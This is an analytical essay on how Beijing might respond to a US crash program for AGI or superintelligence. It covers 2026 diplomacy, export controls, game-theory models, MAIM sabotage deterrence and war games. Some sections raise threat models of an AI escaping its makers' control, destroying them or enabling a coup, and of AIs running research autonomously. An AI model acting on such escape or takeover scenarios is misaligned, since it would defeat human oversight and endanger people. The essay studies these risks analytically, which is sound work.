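After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But on September 26, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term, that AI was still advancing, and that the two sides could keep talking about it, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Xinhua report contains no sign of alarm and no promise to use the American term. Trump signed the renaming order three days later.

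Scholars were blunter. Jiang Yuhao argued in the Chinese journal Cultural Aspect that renaming AI "super intelligence" would not fix its weak effect on productivity, since most of the gains have gone to data center operators and software developers. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarizes his argument. Mei Yang took the new name more seriously in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026) ("From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'"), an essay on how the US was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

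The official reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real superintelligence program, because the ministry had just finished a successful summit and had no reason to quarrel over a word. Still, it is another case in which grand American language did not change Chinese policy.

### Mineral controls

China's quickest replies have come in trade. It already had a system for licensing exports, so it could retaliate almost at once.

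| US move | Chinese reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory, December 2, 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 day |
| Tariffs on most countries, April 2, 2025 | Export licenses for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| Extension of US blacklists to companies' subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | Licenses for more rare earths, with special checks on use in advanced chips and military AI | 10 days |
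| Mythos and US limits on access to it, April to June 2026 | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies, partly in response | 4 to 6 months |

China processes around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many other products. The export licensing it introduced in April 2025 hurt foreign manufacturers within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The US retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software and jet engine parts to China, then lifted those limits that summer as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

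The rules China issued in October 2025 are the closest it has come to a weapon against an American AGI program. They required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses, and they applied to foreign companies that used Chinese material. A Pentagon crash program would fall into both categories. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the rules for a year, and Washington suspended its extension of the blacklists in return.

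A mineral cutoff would do little to a crash program in its first months, because the program would begin by pooling chips that American companies already own, which export controls can't switch off. The cutoff would later hurt the supply of new chips. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets and lasers, and manufacturers coat the insides of some machines with compounds of yttrium, one of the metals on the April list. But manufacturers hold stocks, and the amounts are small enough to smuggle. If Washington gave the program a DX rating, it would also have first claim on the remaining supply, so carmakers would run short long before it did.

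A long cutoff could still slow the program's growth, perhaps by months, and would raise its costs. It would also harm China, whose companies rent and smuggle chips made in the same foreign factories. China's leverage is also shrinking. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon invested in the American mining company MP Materials, which plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028.

Minerals are therefore more useful to Beijing for bargaining than for stopping a US program. In October 2025, Beijing used them to get a major US rule suspended within a month.

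### The draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It made registration of certain transfers abroad compulsory the same day and held a public consultation until November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list also covers biomedicine and solar power, and its 40 new entries consist of 14 bans and 26 restrictions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve the military, critical infrastructure or the core work of government.

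The draft would not restrict Chinese AI companies' ordinary business. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry also said one purpose was to prevent misuse, such as by AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own, which sounds a lot like Mythos.

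These controls would barely affect an American crash program. US labs lead in most areas and could still read whatever Chinese researchers publish. They would lose access only to Chinese companies' unpublished methods, which were never easy to get.

The draft matters more for what Beijing could do at home. Closing off China's best models would be an early step in a secret program, and the government will soon have a legal list it can add them to. It could do this within days or weeks of an American announcement. In 2026, though, even after a real scare and with the option of restricting the models, the government wrote rules that let companies keep spreading them. This is among the most direct evidence on record of its current preference.

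### Limits on travel and takeovers

Beijing has also tried to keep AI companies and their staff from leaving. In April 2026, the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders. The government investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law, and in June it tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology, data or investors.

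China also restricted travel by individuals. Since early 2026, some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In July, China's State Council issued rules that let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control laws in ways that endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The rules took effect on September 15, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which relayed the story, noted that the system required approval for travel but did not ban it completely, and that the authorities expected to add more names.

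China already limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leaders of state-owned companies and some university researchers. It now treats certain engineers at private AI companies in much the same way. A government planning a crash program would want to do this first, to keep those people at home and prevent them from discussing their work abroad. But the sale of Manus offers a simpler explanation, because it showed officials how easily an American company could acquire a promising team.

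The limits would have little effect on a US program. American labs employ many researchers from China, but they have already left, and a secret government program would probably exclude most foreign citizens. Over several years, the limits could reduce new arrivals at American companies. They could also backfire if talented people leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them, a possibility raised in Bloomberg's report.

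Blocking takeovers works faster, because one order can end a deal, but an American crash program wouldn't depend on buying Chinese start-ups. Both measures protect Chinese technology much more than they hinder the United States. They would be useful to Beijing whether it raced or kept spreading AI through its economy.

### AI aid and a new organization

China has also used AI to court developing countries. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He promised to help bring MAZU, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, to 30 countries. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for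 equitable AI governance* (2026). Xi said that AI should be an international effort and not the work of one country.

This offer predates Genesis, as Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". The contrast was surely deliberate, but Beijing had been promoting itself as a champion of poorer countries in AI since at least 2023.

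A thousand training places a year won't slow down an American laboratory. The organization could matter more if Washington launched a crash program, because Beijing would already have a forum for condemning it. Condemnation alone would not stop the program, which needs chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. To do real damage, China would have to persuade governments like these to withhold them, and they have much stronger ties to Washington than to Beijing.

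China's offer of its models may do better with countries that fear depending on American ones. Edelman found that Europeans at the 2026 Munich Security Conference were very anxious about this and asked what would happen if the US cut them off. A few months later, the order on Mythos and Fable briefly left the whole world without either model. A crash program that kept the best American AI secret would deny other countries access permanently. Many of them would probably turn to free Chinese models, though Beijing would need years to build influence this way.

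### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced systems. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed what the word meant. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, jacquesthibs reported.

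The Chinese record has less detail. The main agreement reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". jacquesthibs found little more about AI in Beijing's official account. This makes it hard to tell whether China feels bound by any AI agreement that only the US has described in public.

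This is a weak form of negotiation. The two governments have a channel and a dialogue where they could discuss a US program. But they haven't announced a limit on training or chips, or a way to verify compliance with one, and neither is known to have restrained its own labs in exchange for a step by the other.

Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Beijing still agreed to maintain the trade truce, which expires in January 2027. A year earlier, it had answered a new American rule with mineral controls within ten days. It may have held back this time because the summits were going well for Xi. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*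 (2026) thought he had strengthened his position while the US had gained little. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as the main threats to the calm.

A crash program would threaten China more than any of these. If Congress funded one while the truce held, Beijing's easiest first move would be to ask for limits through the new dialogue and hint at mineral controls if Washington refused. It could do both within days, without diverting chips from Chinese companies. A Chinese AGI program would take far longer to organize, so even if Xi ordered one on the same day, outsiders would probably see diplomacy and trade threats first.

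## What models, war games and scenarios predict

Game theory, war games and written scenarios can be used to explore how Beijing might respond to a full-scale American program, which the record of 2025 and 2026 can't show. But their designers must assume what China's leaders believe about AI, and that assumption often determines the result.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence from its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper concludes that anyone who believes both things should be afraid to race.

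Their argument starts with the risk of war. If Chinese leaders expect an American superintelligence to leave them defenseless, they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, even with a limited attack. They could also keep pace by stealing the research. Better security would make theft harder but leave China with fewer alternatives to using force.

Even if the US avoided a war, it would still have to control the system it built. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a race would tempt both countries to put less effort into that work. A system that could defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it.

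Even an obedient superintelligence could be dangerous for Americans. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China, and could carry out a coup much more easily. A US victory might therefore end American democracy, which is what people who want the US to win usually hope to protect.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war. It could hide its progress, but they think the data centers, power use and chip purchases would give it away. China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could afford to slow down for safety. Or China might not realize what superintelligence means, in which case it wouldn't be racing and the US would have no need to hurry.

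The last possibility is the closest to how Beijing behaved in 2025 and 2026, when it mostly treated AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. In that case, China might not immediately respond to a US crash program with an attack or a rival program. But Congress could hardly fund a crash program without a long public debate about decisive advantage, and that debate could easily lead Chinese leaders to fear that the US would gain one.

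The argument applies less well to AGI than to superintelligence, and the US proposals are mostly for AGI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country might benefit from spreading AGI through its economy even if another country built it first. They expect other countries to keep up militarily if AI improves gradually.

#### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out this view to criticize it. A higher payoff number means a better outcome for that country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

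| Prisoner's dilemma | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If the US refrains, China gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If the US races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by refraining. The US faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

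Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, is a better model. They give the outcomes these values:

| Trust dilemma | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Racing alone is now much worse than mutual restraint, because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its political system. Each country wants to refrain as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

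China wouldn't need much trust in the US to refrain from racing. Let *t* be the probability, in China's view, that the US will refrain. Refraining is worth 10*t* to China, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Refraining is better whenever *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement. However, the threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, China would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the US would refrain.

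They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies that train frontier models also sell them to the public, often using the same kinds of chips for training and for serving customers.

The two games differ on whether countries can avoid a race, but both predict that China would join once the US had visibly started one. Joining gives China a payoff of 2 instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 1 instead of 0 in the trust dilemma. These results support the critics' warning that an American program would produce a Chinese one. But neither game lets China block the program or do well by adopting AI without leading, so matching the US is almost bound to be its best choice.

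#### How beliefs change the game

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. In its model, winning is worth *W*, losing control of superintelligence is worth −*D*, and the winner loses control with probability *d*. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. Building it alone is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, which is negative when *d* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a trust dilemma.

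The threshold is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad *losing the race* would be, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

To predict China's reply, we need to know Beijing's estimate of *d*. Chinese officials have talked much more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. If they consider loss of control very unlikely but come to believe that superintelligence is possible and valuable, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint would be hard to sustain. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion is a small sign that their view of the game could change.

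*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a more general model, built for RAND. Two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one develops AGI first. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. If the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

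The RAND model treats the two countries as identical and equally well informed. This is a poor description of a race in which one has about nine times the other's compute. But in the model, the country that loses the race also benefits from adopting AGI. The closer its benefit is to the winner's, the less reason China has to match a US program. The fast-follower argument in effect depends on the gap between the two benefits being small.

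### Sabotage instead of a rival program

China could also respond to a crash program by trying to disable it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would use sabotage, or the threat of it, to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

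Their paper also directly criticizes the proposed Manhattan Project. They argue that the project's supporters assume China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an American AI escaping control, without trying to prevent it. They expect China to take countermeasures and tension to rise. To succeed, China would only have to keep the American lead from becoming decisive, which wouldn't require as many chips as the US has or equally good researchers.

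*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the threat might be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π, where *V* is what the attacker would gain from a successful strike, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, *V* must be above 9,100 when the chance of success is 10 percent, but only above about 122 when it is 90 percent.

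Nuclear powers hide and protect their weapons so that a first strike is unlikely to destroy them, which makes it safe for both sides to wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is dangerous because the country that comes second is completely dominated, and if the leader loses control of its AI, both countries suffer. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to act before the American program finished.

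#### What would trigger an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and China would have to decide which step was intolerable. It might never act if each step seemed only slightly worse than the last.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that one step does stand out, and they would draw the line there. That step is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors with hardly any human involvement. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

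That helps, but in practice AI takes over research gradually. When Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, Beijing didn't publicly threaten to disable the project. At the time, there was no fleet of AIs doing research without humans that Beijing could have objected to.

#### Could China see it coming?

China would also have to know how far the program had gotten. Frontier models currently need enormous data centers, which are easy to find. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers might later spread the work across many sites or hide it underground, and that seeing a building doesn't reveal how capable the AI inside is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest centers give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that security at most labs is lax enough for a skilled state to learn what it needs.

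The scheme also depends on how much time rivals have to act. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, worried that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years.

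Barnett and Scher (2025), in another MIRI study, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that stability would require the labs' security to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. A crash program run by the Pentagon would presumably try to keep out both.

#### The danger of escalation

The most serious objection is the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They would also be attacking something that most of the world regards as legitimate, because of a theory about what it might become.

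In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a country would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's labs.

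Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would bring many of these dangers, whether or not governments had agreed on rules for sabotage. They want the two sides to discuss thresholds, allow inspections and agree on graduated steps, so that a minor disruption could serve as a warning. Deterrence could then lead to an agreement. This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but it is a proposal for how governments should act, and Beijing and Washington have adopted very little of it.

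The threat also might not make the US stop. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues argue that a country that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so the US might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the program would still be expensive and slow it down.

Sabotage therefore seems possible but far from certain. China would find limited, deniable interference much less dangerous than an open attack, and could carry it out while proposing talks. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argued that even theft could count as sabotage, since it reduces the American lead. Beijing could order such theft before deciding whether to start its own program.

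### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason for China not to match the program. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains economic power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more by using it across many industries than by inventing it first. He says adoption takes decades and depends on "skill infrastructure" (the schools, training programs and professional networks that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers).

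Ding tests this against the usual view that a great power rises by dominating a few new industries. He uses three industrial revolutions.

| Period | What the usual view emphasizes | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain led in new industries such as cotton textiles | Britain had many skilled mechanics who could put machinery to use in other trades |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany led in chemicals and other sciences | The US overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardized parts through manufacturing |
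| Late 20th century | Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips | The US trained more people in computing, used computers more widely, and kept its economic lead |

On this theory, a secret AGI program could be a poor way to gain power. If the US kept its best AI in a few guarded laboratories, American factories and hospitals would get little from it. China could ignore the program, train more engineers and use slightly worse models throughout its economy, which would also suit its AI+ initiative.

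But Ding doesn't think China is good at diffusion. In a 2023 article on the country's "diffusion deficit", he found that China scored much higher on international measures of producing new technology than on measures of adopting it. Its success with consumer services such as mobile payments can hide slow adoption by ordinary businesses. He compares China to the postwar Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led observers to overestimate its strength. His figures predate AI+, and Chinese manufacturers have since adopted a good deal of AI, but Scott Singer has similar doubts about the initiative.

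Even if China is weak at diffusion, Beijing may keep pursuing it. The leadership may not believe the problem exists, or may see the AI+ initiative as the way to fix it. If AI+ failed badly, though, officials who wanted a concentrated national program would have a stronger argument.

#### What if AGI can deploy itself?

Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them. To use electric motors well, for example, people had to redesign their factories. AGI might be able to write the software a hospital needs, train the staff, and fix problems as they come up. If so, the shortage of engineers that matters so much in Ding's account would no longer hold a country back, and the country that controlled AGI could spread it very quickly.

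A company would still need electricity, machines and permission to use its customers' data. Managers and regulators would have to trust the results, and workers might resist. Rendall and colleagues note that skeptics expect such delays even with brilliant AI, because new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. AGI would still take time to spread, though probably less than electricity did.

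AGI that deployed itself could also help China more than the US. Ding's evidence suggests that China struggles to put technology to use, so it would gain a lot from a system that did this for it. China could get that benefit without building AGI first, by using a capable open-weight model or a stolen one. But if an American program kept its AGI secret for years, China would have neither option.

A bigger problem for the theory is that it deals with economic strength over decades, and a decisive military advantage might not require AI to spread through the economy. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power without having any industrial use. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine superhuman AI scientists quickly inventing new weapons for one government. Chinese leaders can answer a US program with more adoption if they think AGI is like electricity, but that won't make them feel safe if they think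 it is like the bomb.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose avoiding American dominance through AGI is worth 100 to China. Let *p* be the probability Beijing assigns to AGI being near, *q* the chance that a Chinese program would catch up, and *s* the chance that China could block the American program by other means. Continuing with diffusion is the baseline and scores zero. If mirroring the American program costs 5 and blocking it costs 2, mirroring is worth 100*pq* − 5 and blocking is worth 100*ps* − 2.

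Suppose that *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.3 before the US program. The launch raises *p* to 0.3, because Chinese leaders conclude that Washington must know something they don't. It also lowers *q* to 0.2, because the US is moving faster. *s* stays at 0.25.

| China's reply | Before the US program | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | −3.5 | 1 |
| Blocking | −0.75 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion | 0 | 0 |

Diffusion is the best choice at first, despite the enormous stakes, because Beijing doubts that AGI is coming. After the launch, blocking and mirroring both beat diffusion, but blocking is much better. Mirroring would beat blocking only if *q* were above 0.35. China's shortage of chips suggests a low *q*, so the example favors an asymmetric response.

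The result depends heavily on how much the launch raises Beijing's estimate of *p*. If *p* rose only to 0.07, mirroring would be worth −3.6 and blocking −0.25, so China would do best to carry on as before. American talk of a Manhattan Project and "Super Intelligence" seems to have had a similarly small effect so far. With these costs, blocking becomes worthwhile once *p* passes 0.08, but mirroring doesn't break even until *p* is above 0.25.

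Protecting the American program from sabotage and theft could push China toward a program of its own, much as Katzke and Futerman's dilemma implies. If *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.2 and better security cuts *s* to 0.08, blocking is worth only 0.4 to China, less than the 1 it gets from mirroring.

If, as Ding's theory suggests, China could adopt AGI a few years late and lose little, the value at stake might be about 20 instead of 100. After the US launch, mirroring would then be worth −3.8 and blocking −0.5, so diffusion would again be China's best option.

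The sketch leaves out the danger of war. A 5 percent chance that blocking led to a conflict with a loss of 200 would lower the value of blocking by 10, to −4.5, well below mirroring. It omits negotiation too, which China might lose almost nothing by trying. China could also combine replies. If blocking and mirroring had independent chances of success, doing both after the US launch would be worth 5, slightly less than blocking alone.

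The example omits other factors that matter just as much. The US would respond to whatever China did, and the probabilities would change as both countries learned more. A Chinese program might lose control of its own AI. Taking chips away from companies could hurt China more than the example assumes, especially if AI+ was working. Xi might also care about prestige or his own hold on power, which the calculation leaves out. The example can't establish which reply is most likely, but it shows that Beijing's belief in AGI could matter more than its ability to build it.

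### War games and expert forecasts

In a war game, people play the governments, so nobody has to write down the governments' preferences as numbers. The longest-running one about AI is Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments, including the US and China, and technology companies. They compete and negotiate over several turns while their AI becomes more capable, and facilitators decide the results of their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions held over four years.

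The players often reached international agreements, but these tended to be fragile. Cybersecurity was crucial to who got ahead. Katzke and Futerman also note that teams falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. According to Gruetzemacher and his colleagues, such a team would probably feel justified in attacking, because it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

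These results fit an asymmetric response better than a simple race, with the large qualification that the players know the game is about transformative AI and that somebody may well build it. In the worked example's terms, they start with *p* close to 1. At that level, with the other numbers as they were after the launch, mirroring would be worth 15 and blocking 23, so almost anyone would abandon diffusion. The game can help predict what China might do once its leaders were convinced, but not whether a US program would convince them.

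The report also rests on facilitators' observations of many different groups, and the players weren't members of the Politburo. Someone who plays China for a day doesn't have to worry about unemployed graduates or indebted provinces, and can order an attack much more easily because nobody will be killed.

Some AGI exercises have no China team. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, the players act as senior US national security officials facing an AI crisis. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in American planning, but the organizers decide how China behaves.

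Experts have made more forecasts about AGI itself than about how governments would respond to it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect it much sooner. These forecasts are relevant to what Beijing should believe about AGI, but they don't include a probability that it would start a national program.

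Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, though they don't put a number on this judgment. They note that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, but warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Based on their own judgment, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a scenario where the US government races for control of AI, and medium in one where private companies continue much as they do today.

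### AI 2027 compared with 2026

AI 2027 made an unusually specific prediction about China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were predicting a race rather than endorsing one.

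In the AI 2027 scenario, China tries to match the US push for AGI. Its leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalize the country's AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, which builds a giant data center beside a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese spies also steal the best model from OpenBrain, the leading US AI company.

| Subject | AI 2027, for mid-2026 | What had happened by December 2026 |
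|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of the world's AI compute | About 12 percent | About 10 percent at the end of 2025 |
| Gap between the best models | About 6 months | About 4 to 8 months in the summer, probably more since |
| Control of research | The state starts to merge leading efforts | No public order to merge; companies still compete |
| Use of chips | Almost half of the country's compute serves one collective, and most new chips go to one site | Chips remain spread among many companies |
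| Researchers | The best will move to a secure site | Some need permission to travel abroad, but they still work for their own companies |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues were close on compute and on the gap between US and Chinese models, the conditions they expected to push China into centralizing. They were wrong about what its leaders would do, at least in public. Beijing discussed closing the country's best models but let companies keep releasing them. A secret project might exist, but one that used almost half of the country's AI compute would be very difficult to hide.

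This is useful evidence against the idea that falling behind will automatically make China mobilize, but weaker evidence against the claim that a US crash program would. In AI 2027, China starts to centralize because of a private American company's progress, before Washington takes control of the industry. Neither the scenario's trigger nor anything that happened in 2026 was a government program openly aimed at AGI.

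Timing may also partly explain the missed date. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI was already speeding up research considerably, and Chinese leaders understood what that meant. Real American companies made rapid progress in 2026, but Beijing gave little sign of drawing the same conclusion. If Chinese leaders do so in 2027 or 2028, the prediction will look early instead of wrong, and it will be hard to tell whether an American program or the technology itself changed their minds.
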